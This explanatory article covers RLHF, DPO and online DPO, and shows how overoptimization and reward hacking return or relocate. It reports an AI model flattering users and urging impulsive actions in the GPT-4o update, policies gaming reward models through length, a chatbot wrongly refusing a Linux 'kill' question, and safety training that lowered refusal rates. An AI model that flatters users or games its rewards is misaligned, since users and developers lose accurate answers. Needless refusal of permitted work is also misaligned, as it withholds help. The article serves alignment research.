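# How alignment techniques bring back the flaws they were built to remove

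## What a recurring flaw is, and how language models are aligned

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems behave as their designers and users intend. For language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, most of this work happens after the model has learned to predict text from a very large body of writing. Developers then train it further on examples of good answers, people's judgments about which of two answers is better, or automatic checks. Much of this training targets particular flaws, such as ignoring instructions, making up facts, helping with dangerous requests, and flattering the user. With several of these techniques, a flaw disappeared after a fix and then came back, appeared somewhere else, or was replaced by the opposite flaw.

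In one case, in April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its model GPT-4o and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and anger, and urged them toward impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal (a score that training pushes upward) based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked like an improvement on its own, together weakened an older signal that had been keeping sycophancy down.

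### What counts as a cycle

A cycle of this kind has four parts: an identified flaw, a fix aimed at it, evidence that the fix worked (at least by the measurements of the time), and later evidence that the flaw came back. The third part is the main test of whether a case counts, because if the fix never worked, the flaw never went away. This evidence is a little weak in the GPT-4o episode. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, so it judged only afterward that the older signal had held the flaw in check. That judgment is plausible, since OpenAI describes the earlier version's responses as more balanced.

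"Came back" covers three outcomes. In a return, the same flaw reappears, as sycophancy did in GPT-4o. In a relocation, the flaw moves to a part of the system that nobody is measuring. Suppose a developer penalizes compliments at the start of answers and then checks the result by counting them. The model might stop praising a user's bad business plan but still recommend that the user invest in it. The count would fall to zero even though the model still tended to tell users what they wanted to hear.

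The remaining outcome is overcorrection, where the opposite error replaces the flaw. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reproduces a well-known example from 2023, in which a chatbot refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, which means stopping a running program. Lambert cautions against blaming the training method alone for such refusals, since the developers' data guidelines and the standing instructions they gave the deployed model also contributed. Identifying the cause matters more for overcorrection than for return, because a flaw that reappears is a problem whatever the cause, while an opposite error belongs to the cycle only if the fix produced it.

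Two kinds of problem do not count as recurring flaws. The first is an unrelated new bug. If an update makes a model more truthful but also breaks its formatting of tables, the formatting is a separate problem. The second is a known drawback that the designers accepted in advance. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described how OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models and reported that the training lowered performance on some standard language tests. The paper called this an "alignment tax" and offered a way to reduce it, so developers who adopted the method later knew about the drawback.

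Whether a side effect is a known tradeoff or an overcorrection depends on what the designers expected, which can be hard for outsiders to establish. Extra refusals are a tradeoff if the developer predicted and accepted them, but an overcorrection if the developer learned about them from angry users after release, even though the model may behave identically in both cases.

### The training pipeline

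Most of the documented cycles involve reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a number called the reward, and changes so as to earn more of it. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so RLHF learns one from people's choices. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) set out an early version, in which people watched pairs of short clips of an agent's behavior and picked the one they preferred. InstructGPT's version for language models became the standard recipe, and it has four steps.

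Alignment begins with a model that can only continue text. If asked for the capital of France, such a model may well continue with more questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy (Lambert's example). In supervised fine-tuning, people write good answers to a range of prompts, and developers train the model to reproduce them one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and used roughly 13,000 prompts for this step. Developers then train one copy of the resulting model with reinforcement learning. This copy is called the policy, a rule that gives each possible response a probability. They keep another copy frozen as the reference model and measure how far the policy has drifted from it.

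The second step is to collect comparisons. Contractors ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt. A ranking of $K$ responses contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so ranking nine responses gives 36 comparisons. These comparisons capture a narrower set of preferences than the phrase "human feedback" suggests. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure aligned the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers. They also told contractors to put helpfulness first when labeling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

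Third, developers fit a reward model: a separate language model, altered so that it outputs a single number for a prompt and a response. The comparisons are noisy (InstructGPT's contractors disagreed with one another more than a quarter of the time), so developers need a way to get from inconsistent choices to consistent scores. They use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It assumes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of a person preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

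$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. A lead of one point gives about 0.73, and a lead of two points about 0.88. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* compares this to chess, where the gap between two players' Elo ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other.

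Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until the choices people actually made look probable. For each pair, with $y_w$ the response people preferred and $y_l$ the one they rejected, training minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

If the reward model scores the preferred response two points higher than the other response, the loss is about 0.13. If it scores the preferred response two points lower, the loss is about 2.13, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses.

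This formula depends only on differences in score, so adding 100 points to every response's score changes nothing, and a reward of 7 means nothing by itself. The formula also places all responses to a prompt on one scale, so the reward model produces a single ordering even if some people like terse answers and others like chatty ones. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce all three preferences. Lambert calls the model a useful approximation that often works well, which seems about right.

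The fourth step optimizes the policy. The policy generates a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. InstructGPT used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how much the policy can change in one update. This step needs prompts but no new human labels, so developers can train the policy against the fixed reward model for as long as they like.

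### The training objective and KL divergence

The policy does not maximize the reward alone. The standard objective subtracts a charge for moving away from the reference model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, and $\beta$ is a number the developers choose. The first term is the average reward of the policy's responses. The second is the KL penalty, which Ouyang and colleagues added to limit overoptimization, where further training keeps raising the reward but no longer improves the responses.

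KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_y P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

Take a prompt with only two possible responses, A and B. The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and after some training the policy gives A 0.9 and B 0.1. Then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = 0.9\,\ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1\,\ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.529 - 0.161 \approx 0.37 \text{ nats},$$

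a nat being the unit that goes with natural logarithms. If the policy had not moved, the answer would be zero. Researchers often speak of "KL distance", but this is loose, because the measure depends on direction: swapping the two sets of probabilities in this example gives about 0.51 nats.

The same example shows what $\beta$ does. Suppose A scores 2.2 points higher than B and $\beta$ is 1. Raising the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.9 increases the average reward by $0.4 \times 2.2 = 0.88$ and incurs a penalty of 0.37, for a net gain of 0.51. Raising it to 1 increases the reward by 1.10 but incurs a penalty of 0.69, for a net gain of only 0.41. The best policy therefore still produces B about one time in ten. If $\beta$ is 0.1 instead, the penalty for certainty is just 0.07, and the net gain is 1.03, against 0.84 for stopping at 0.9. The best policy then almost never produces B. This does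 little harm if the reward model was right about A, but if it was wrong, the policy gives the worse answer nearly every time.

A real policy has too many possible responses to sum over, so training software estimates the divergence using responses that the policy generates. For each response, it subtracts the log probability under the reference model from the log probability under the policy. The penalty gets large when the policy often produces text that the reference model would almost never produce. Some researchers express the same idea as a limit on the divergence instead of a penalty. For example, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) maximize the reward under such a limit in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*.

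Developers have since changed almost every piece of this recipe. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Many developers also use verifiable rewards, which come from a check such as running a program's tests or comparing an answer with the known solution. In some of the 2026 recipes that Lambert describes, developers start with general supervised fine-tuning, train specialist models with heavy reinforcement learning, and then train one final model to match all the specialists. RLHF is now one stage among several, but most implementations of it still include a KL term measured against a reference model.

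### Goodhart's law, and proxy and gold rewards

The reward model only approximates what people want, and training optimizes the policy against that approximation. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, warned that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes." The more familiar wording, which Lambert traces to a 1996 essay by Hoskin, is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Both versions are called Goodhart's law. In RLHF, the policy can drift toward long, confident-sounding answers that score well but help no more than before. It can also repeat rare tokens that raise the score because of a quirk in the reward model. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a high reward through behavior the designers did not want.

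To study the problem, researchers need two scores. The proxy reward is the score that training maximizes. The gold reward is a more trusted score that training does not optimize, and researchers use it to check whether quality really rose. Human judgment would be the obvious gold reward, but collecting it throughout a long training run costs too much. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a large reward model in place of human labelers. They had it label pairs of responses, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and then trained the policy against the smaller models. Aouad and colleagues used the same design in 2026 with a much larger gold model.

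This design allows precise measurement, but this kind of gold reward is itself only a proxy for people's judgment. An experiment can show how far the small model's scores depart from the large one's. If the large model has its own flaw, such as a bias toward long answers, the experiment will count longer answers as an improvement.

Gao and colleagues also work through the simplest way for a proxy to mislead. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold score plus random noise, with both normally distributed around zero. Picking responses with a high proxy score $s$ then selects partly for quality and partly for lucky noise, and the gold score to expect is

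$$\mathbb{E}[\text{gold} \mid \text{proxy} = s] = s \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}.$$

If quality and noise vary equally, half of the apparent gain is real. More optimization still helps, but by less than the proxy reward suggests. For the gold reward to fall while the proxy reward rises, something else has to go wrong. A likely cause is that training moves the policy toward responses unlike any in the comparison data, where the reward model's scores carry little information. Keeping the policy close to the reference model should help, which is the usual argument for the KL penalty.

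Overoptimization differs from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task, judged by the same measure. An overoptimized policy gets better at earning the proxy reward, even on new prompts, but the proxy reward is the wrong measure of success.

Adversarial training, a technique that began outside RLHF, suffers from a problem related to overfitting. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, to make a model fail. For example, faint changes to the pixels of a photograph can lead an image classifier to label a panda as a gibbon. Adversarial training adds such inputs to the training data so that the model learns to resist them. However, the model's resistance to new attacks can start to worsen while its resistance on the training data keeps improving. This is called robust overfitting.

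## Overoptimization after the reward model was removed

In RLHF, a policy overoptimizes by exploiting errors in the reward model, so removing the reward model looked like a way to remove the problem. Researchers also wanted to drop it because training a second large model and scoring fresh responses throughout reinforcement learning take a lot of computing power, and because the reinforcement learning stage is hard to tune. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu et al., 2024) describes the whole process as often complex and brittle.

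DPO, released on May 29, 2023, replaced the reward model and reinforcement learning with one round of supervised training on preference pairs. In the Stanford lecture *Life after DPO*, Lambert (2024) called it extremely simple to implement and noted that it scales well with existing software for training across many machines. According to captions from the original paper, reproduced in the forum post *Direct Preference Optimization in One Minute*, DPO earned the highest expected reward at every level of KL divergence and beat PPO's best performance at summarization with GPT-4 as the judge.

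### Deriving the DPO loss

DPO starts from the same KL-penalized objective as RLHF. For a single prompt $x$, the quantity to maximize is

$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\left[ r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right].$$

The first step is to find the policy that maximizes it. The answer has a closed form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

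This policy takes the reference model's probabilities, multiplies each by a factor that grows with the reward, and divides by $Z(x)$ so that they add up to 1. To check that it is the best policy, solve the formula for $r(x,y)$ and put the result back into the objective. The reference probabilities cancel, and what remains is

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

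The first term does not depend on the policy. KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two sets of probabilities match, so the maximum is at $\pi = \pi^*$. In the earlier example with two equally likely responses, A scored 2.2 points higher than B and $\beta$ was 1. The formula makes A about nine times as likely as B ($e^{2.2} \approx 9$), which gives the same probabilities as before, 0.9 and 0.1.

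Developers cannot use this formula directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every response the model could possibly write. DPO gets around this by running the formula backwards. Solved for the reward, it reads

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

So anyone who knows the best policy and the reference model can work out the reward, up to a constant for each prompt. In the example, A's probability went from 0.5 to 0.9 and B's from 0.5 to 0.1. The logarithms of 0.9/0.5 and 0.1/0.5 are about 0.59 and −1.61, which differ by the original 2.2 points.

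The last step is to substitute this expression into the Bradley–Terry model. The term with $Z(x)$ is the same for both responses, so it cancels. Replacing $\pi^*$ with the policy in training gives the DPO loss for one preference pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \right).$$

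This is the loss for fitting a reward model, with the reward model's score replaced by a log ratio of probabilities, $\beta \log (\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, called the implicit reward. As Lambert explains, the loss falls as the log ratio of the chosen response grows relative to that of the rejected one. DPO therefore still fits a reward to the comparisons, but, as the original paper's subtitle "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model" suggests, the reward is now a property of the policy.

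The equivalence with RLHF depends on strong assumptions, including that the data covers the responses the model might give and that the network can represent the ideal policy exactly. Real datasets cover only a tiny fraction of those responses. *Your DPO Algorithm is Secretly a Misspecified Reward Estimator*, a talk hosted by the research organization FAR.AI, plays on the DPO paper's subtitle. "Misspecified" means that the correct answer may not be among those the model can express.

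Soon after DPO's release, one commenter on the forum post *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* wrote that it "should totally resolve the robustness concern" with ordinary RLHF, which is that a policy will exploit its reward model. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI doubted this because DPO's derivation starts from the RLHF objective, so he expected similar incentives. He suspected that "the problem of reward hacking has shifted from an explicit to implicit problem", though he said he was not confident, and he suggested a study like Gao and colleagues' work on reward models.

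### Measuring overoptimization without a proxy reward

Rafailov and colleagues ran a study of this kind in 2024 on three methods that they group as direct alignment algorithms: DPO, identity preference optimization (IPO) and sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC). All three compute the same margin $m$, which is the implicit reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one, but they turn it into a loss differently. DPO uses $-\log \sigma(m)$, IPO uses $(m-1)^2$ and SLiC uses $\max(0, 1-m)$.

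| Margin | DPO loss | IPO loss | SLiC loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 4 | 0 |

With DPO, a larger margin between the preferred and rejected responses always gives a lower loss, so training keeps pushing them apart. SLiC stops pushing at a margin of 1, and IPO pulls the margin back if it goes past 1. IPO's designers argued that DPO's loss does not effectively enforce the KL constraint. If a pair appears only once in a dataset, the preference looks unanimous, and making the rejected response less likely can always lower the loss further, whatever the value of $\beta$.

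The researchers trained three models from Pythia, a family of openly available language models, to summarize Reddit posts. The models had 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The researchers tried seven values of $\beta$ for each method and model size. A small $\beta$ gives the policy a wide "KL budget," meaning it can move far from the reference model. GPT-4 compared the policy's summaries with those in the dataset, and the policy's win rate served as the gold reward.

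With all three methods, the win rate rose, peaked and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Runs with wide KL budgets peaked after only a quarter of one epoch (a single pass through the training data), and from then on their summaries got worse while the divergence kept growing. This early peak seems like the most informative result in the paper, because preference training has not repeated any comparisons by then, so the decline cannot come from seeing the same pairs again. The researchers found similar trends with another model, Gemma 2 2B, and with a dataset of conversations labeled for helpfulness and harmlessness.

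They also fitted the curve that Gao and colleagues had used for reinforcement learning against a reward model:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}.$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data, and the curve peaks where $\log d = a/b - 1$. The curve fit DPO-style training well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$ fit about equally well. The fit is therefore good evidence that quality rises and then falls with distance from the reference model in both kinds of training, but weaker evidence that both follow this particular law.

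Developers would have trouble noticing the decline from the usual training statistics. One natural check is accuracy, the share of pairs in which the implicit reward ranks the preferred response above the rejected one. For DPO and SLiC, accuracy had little or no relation to the win rate. IPO showed a weak positive relation, but only because larger models did better on both measures, and it disappeared within any one model size. The training loss was no more informative. With DPO, the loss can keep improving while the summaries get worse, and a developer will find out only by generating summaries and judging them. In RLHF, a developer can at least ask people to judge the responses that the reward model scores highest.

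### Length as a shortcut

People who compare responses often favor longer ones, and DPO policies exploit this just as RLHF policies do. Rafailov and colleagues describe earlier work by Ryan Park and others in which the responses of DPO-trained models kept getting longer after the models' win rate had stopped improving. Park's group added a length penalty to the loss.

Rafailov and colleagues tried the length correction on the 2.8-billion-parameter model, and it did not flatten the hump, so length does not seem to be the whole problem. The corrected model won more often once the comparison adjusted for length, but it still overoptimized, possibly more than before. Over part of the KL range, it also did worse than the uncorrected model.

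The researchers then regressed the implicit reward on length, using held-out prompts, and found that length explained more of the reward in smaller models and in models with tighter KL budgets. They hypothesize that a policy with little room to change relies on the simplest features that separate good responses from bad ones, though one regression does not establish the cause. If so, a tight KL budget limits the damage from drifting too far but increases reliance on length.

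Larger models and IPO both reduced overoptimization, though neither eliminated it completely. The 1-billion-parameter model drifted furthest from its reference model and began to overoptimize almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to it. IPO kept the divergence lower for a given $\beta$, and the largest model showed little or no overoptimization when trained with it. This is encouraging for today's much larger models, but a trend across three small sizes is weak evidence of how far the improvement continues.

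### Where the probability goes

Part of the explanation is that the loss depends only on the ratio between two probabilities. Suppose the reference model and the initial policy both give a preferred response and a rejected response a probability of 0.10 each. During training, the probability of the preferred response falls to 0.05 and that of the rejected response to 0.005. The preferred response is now ten times as likely as the rejected one, so the loss has improved (from 0.69 to 0.58 if $\beta$ is 0.1). But the combined probability of the two responses has fallen from 0.20 to 0.055, and the missing 0.145 has moved to responses that nobody compared. The loss is the same whether those responses are good or terrible. Whole responses have far smaller probabilities in practice, but the arithmetic is the same.

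Rafailov and colleagues call the objective under-constrained. Their simplest example has three possible responses, and the data contains one vote for the first over the second and one for the second over the first. The loss is at its minimum when the policy gives the first two responses a probability of 0.5 each, but also when it always produces the third, which appears nowhere in the data. They prove that, under certain conditions, a loss of this type has infinitely many minima that put probability on unseen responses. In a toy problem with a single preference pair, DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data. So IPO's better results on the summaries do not mean that it solves this problem.

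Reward models have the same weakness, since their loss also depends only on differences between scores and doesn't determine the scores of unseen responses. In RLHF, though, those scores affect the policy only through the reinforcement learning stage, where the policy generates its own responses and an explicit KL penalty discourages it from moving far from the reference model. DPO turns the implicit reward into a policy without that stage, so anything the comparisons leave undetermined directly affects the model's behavior.

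Researchers disagree about how much of the decline is due to gaps in the data. In *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) cite experiments by Yunhao Tang and others in which methods that train on a fixed dataset got worse faster than methods that keep sampling from the policy. Gaps in the data could not convincingly explain the difference.

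It is less obvious why the preferred response should become less likely, since raising its probability would also improve the loss. One reason is that developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses. The reference model therefore already gives these responses a high probability, and a policy that moves away from it in any direction will tend to lower that probability. Some decline is therefore harmless. When Rafailov and colleagues plotted win rates against this decline, they got another hump, with summaries improving at first as the preferred responses became less likely and then getting worse.

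Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, offer another reason. They calculate that the DPO loss pushes on the rejected response's probability $\pi(y_w \mid x)/\pi(y_l \mid x)$ times as strongly as on the preferred response's. In the example above, this factor starts at 1 and reaches 10. Training increasingly works to suppress the rejected response, and because the two responses often share words and patterns, the preferred response's probability falls too. In their toy model, with four prompts and ten responses, the preferred responses gained probability at first, then lost it to two responses that never appeared in the comparisons.

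This argument depends somewhat on the choice of scale, because the two pushes are always equal and opposite when measured in log probabilities. Whether the preferred response's probability falls depends on how changes to one response affect the other through the network.

### Refusal training that produced fewer refusals

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, studied how overoptimization persists without a reward model. They use the term likelihood displacement for cases where the average log probability of the preferred responses falls while the training loss improves. The displacement is benign if the responses that become more likely are about as good as the preferred ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

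The researchers began with a simple form of preference training. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to answer with one token whether it agreed. They trained three models, with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters, on one prompt at a time. In every run, the probability of the preferred token fell at some point, by between 0.21 and 0.96. When they trained the smallest model, OLMo-1B, to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 on average, and much of it went to "Yes". The size of the fall is a poor guide to the harm. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the tokens that gained were variants of "yes" with different capitals or spacing.

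The "No" and "Never" result has a fairly simple geometric explanation. A language model represents each token by a vector (a list of numbers), and a token becomes more likely when the model's internal state points in that token's direction. Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" moves the state along the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never". The two words have similar meanings, so the subtraction cancels most of what they share. As an invented example, suppose "No" is (1, 0), "Never" is (1.2, 1) and "Yes" is (−1, 0). The difference is then (−0.2, −1). A small step in that direction changes the tokens' scores in proportion to −0.2 for "No", −1.24 for "Never" and +0.2 for "Yes". This raises "No" relative to "Never", as intended, but it also raises "Yes" relative to both.

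For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of similarity called the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, score. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the internal vectors that the model computes while processing the preferred response, and $H_l$ the same sum for the rejected one. Then

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \lVert H_w \rVert^2,$$

where the first term measures how far the two sums point the same way. A higher score means more similar responses and, according to the theory, more displacement. To test this, they trained models on groups of 512 pairs with different scores. The higher the scores in a group, the more the preferred responses lost probability. Counting how many edits turn one response into the other, which earlier work had suggested as a warning sign, did not predict displacement.

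The researchers then used safety training to try to make two models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse dangerous requests more often. Both already refused most of them. For each unsafe prompt, the model wrote two responses, an automatic judge labeled each one as a refusal or not, and refusals were preferred. A separate reward model broke ties. After DPO on these pairs, Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. Rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts.

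The models refused less after training, even though refusal was the only goal. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so training mostly taught the models to prefer one refusal over another. This moved probability away from both, and some of it went to answers that complied with the request. In other cases, refusals often drop because developers are also trying to make models more helpful.

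Razin and colleagues fixed the problem by keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, adjusted for length. Refusal rates then rose instead of falling. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but beyond that the rates dropped again. Adding a supervised term to the loss also prevented the drop, though it raised refusals less. Training on a more varied set of human-labeled responses from many models prevented it too, and the preferred responses gained probability. The failure therefore seems avoidable, at least when someone knows to look for it. It is most likely when a developer takes a model that already behaves fairly well and trains it further on pairs of its own responses, which is a common practice.

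### Return or relocation

If we look only at output quality, overoptimization seems to return after the reward model is removed. Responses improve, peak and then get worse as the policy moves away from the reference model, much as they do in RLHF. Length exploitation is the clearest example, because the comparisons contain the same bias and lead to the same behavior with or without a reward model.

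For the rest, relocation seems like the better description. In RLHF, the error is in the reward model's scores, and the policy exploits it by generating responses that score higher than they should. In DPO, which has no separate reward model and generates no responses during training, the error is in the probabilities the policy gives to responses outside the dataset. Neither the loss nor the ranking accuracy measures these probabilities. Gleave's guess that the problem had become implicit was close, although the mechanism researchers later found has less to do with high implicit rewards than with probability shifting to responses the dataset doesn't cover.

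DPO simplified preference training and reduced the compute it needed, and those gains lasted. It is less clear that DPO ever removed overoptimization. The original results showed that it earned more reward for a given amount of drift, but they did not show that quality holds up as the drift continues. People seem to have believed that DPO had dealt with reward hacking mostly because there was no reward model to hack.

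### Repairs to offline training

Researchers have since proposed many repairs that keep DPO offline, meaning that it trains on a fixed set of responses. Nguyen and colleagues trace the problem to a brake that stops working. Near the start of training, the DPO loss contains a term that acts like a KL penalty, but the match holds only if the responses in the data are ones the current policy would produce. As the policy moves away from the reference model, the term restrains it on old responses and not on new ones. Their repair, importance sampling, multiplies each pair's loss by

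$$w = \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} \cdot \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)},$$

with a cap on $w$ to stop a few pairs from dominating. In the earlier example, the two ratios are 0.5 and 0.05, so $w$ is 0.025 and the pair now counts for a fortieth of what it did at the start. A pair therefore loses its influence once training has pushed both of its responses down. Nguyen and colleagues report less overoptimization, especially with small values of $\beta$, where ordinary DPO does worst. Still, the method only reweights existing comparisons, and cannot say whether an unseen response is any good.

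In *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) let the reference model change during training. Their method either blends some of the policy into the reference model at every step or replaces the reference model with the current policy at fixed intervals. They suspect that ordinary DPO has trouble reversing the decline once preferred responses start to lose probability, and that resetting the reference model helps. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of general helpfulness that adjusts for length, their best version raised a Llama 3 model's win rate from 18.2% to 27.7% with DPO and from 14.4% to 29.5% with IPO. Responses also scored higher than with ordinary training at the same distance from the original model. The gains depend heavily on the settings. On Reddit summaries, the method had a small advantage over DPO with a blending weight of 0.6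 but lost 75% of comparisons with a weight of 0.8.

Another repair keeps the simple supervised training but brings back the reward model. *Robust Preference Optimization Through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch et al., 2025) trains the policy so that its implicit reward matches the scores of explicit reward models. The method uses a family of these models in the hope that at least one is a reasonable guide.

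Work on the problem continued into 2026. *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO* (2025) and *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) both seek fixes with mathematical guarantees. Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization*, write that earlier improvements to offline methods have limited effect and still require tuning settings such as $\beta$ for each task. *Align Generative Artificial Intelligence with Human Preferences* (2026), a paper on managing online reviews, makes the opposite criticism, that DPO is too conservative because it ties the policy too closely to the reference model, and proposes a looser constraint. Both criticisms could be right, since a single value of $\beta$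 may be too loose for some responses and too tight for others.

Methods that sample from the current policy often do better than offline ones. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) acknowledges this but still defends work on offline methods. Offline training remains attractive where sampling is expensive. *OffSeeker* (2026) used DPO to train an agent for long research tasks, for which online reinforcement learning would have cost much more. A language model scored several attempts at each task, and the developers paired the two best with the two worst, which gave about 21,000 pairs. They did this to get high-quality data, but it should also help to avoid the near-identical pairs that caused trouble in the refusal experiments. Choosing pairs this way also makes the training depend on a separate model's scores again.

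## Why separate reward signals came back, and reward hacking with them

A fixed set of comparisons becomes less useful for training as the policy moves away from the responses in it. The natural remedy is to compare responses that the current policy generates, but people cannot label new responses throughout a training run, so a reward model usually scores them instead. Online DPO therefore keeps DPO's loss but usually needs a separate reward model, even though DPO was attractive because it didn't need one.

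### Online DPO

Developers first fit an ordinary reward model to the human comparisons. The policy then writes several responses to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses form a new preference pair. The policy trains on these pairs with the DPO loss, and the updated policy writes the next batch. Developers can refresh the responses at every training step (fully online) or every few steps (semi-online).

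It is a little strange that a separate reward model should help, since it learns from the same comparisons that offline DPO uses, and the new responses come with no new human judgments. Training a reward model on those comparisons can lose information but cannot add any. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury et al., 2025) proved that online and offline training should reach the same policy under idealized assumptions, the most important being that the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of rewards.

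They then ran a controlled comparison using Pythia models that summarize Reddit posts. Offline and online DPO started from the same fine-tuned model and used the same loss, hyperparameters and number of training steps, so only the training pairs differed. For online DPO, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, and the ones the reward model scored highest and lowest became the training pair. With GPT-4o as the judge, online DPO's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher, and the gap stayed about that size when they used smaller fractions of the human data. A round of online training also improved a policy that had already finished offline DPO.

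One proposed explanation, called the generation-verification gap, is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A limited set of comparisons may be enough to learn a decent judge but not to learn a good writer directly. Online training learns the judge first, then searches only among policies that score well with it. In support of this, a reward model much smaller than the policy picked out summaries about as well as a full-sized one did.

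If this explanation is right, online training should stop helping when judging a summary is as hard as writing one. Two experiments tested this. With two-word summaries, online training added about one point. It added nothing when summaries were scored by how many words they shared, in order, with a human-written one. A judge has to know the human summary to score this way, and a model that knows it could write it out. Rival explanations fit the results less well. Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely changed the result, so the benefit doesn't seem to come from having more training pairs. This evidence is fairly persuasive for summarization, though both tasks also differ from ordinary summarization in other ways.

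The benefit extends to chat. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained Llama-3.1-8B on real user prompts and measured its win rate on AlpacaEval 2. Offline DPO reached 38.3% and online DPO 60.1%, and refreshing the responses every five steps did just as well. But the policy exploited the reward model's preference for long answers, so responses kept growing, and the researchers had to select checkpoints by a length-adjusted reward. Training on chat alone also cut accuracy on a set of math problems from 47.4% to 35.0%. Mixing in math problems with automatically checked answers raised it to 57.3%.

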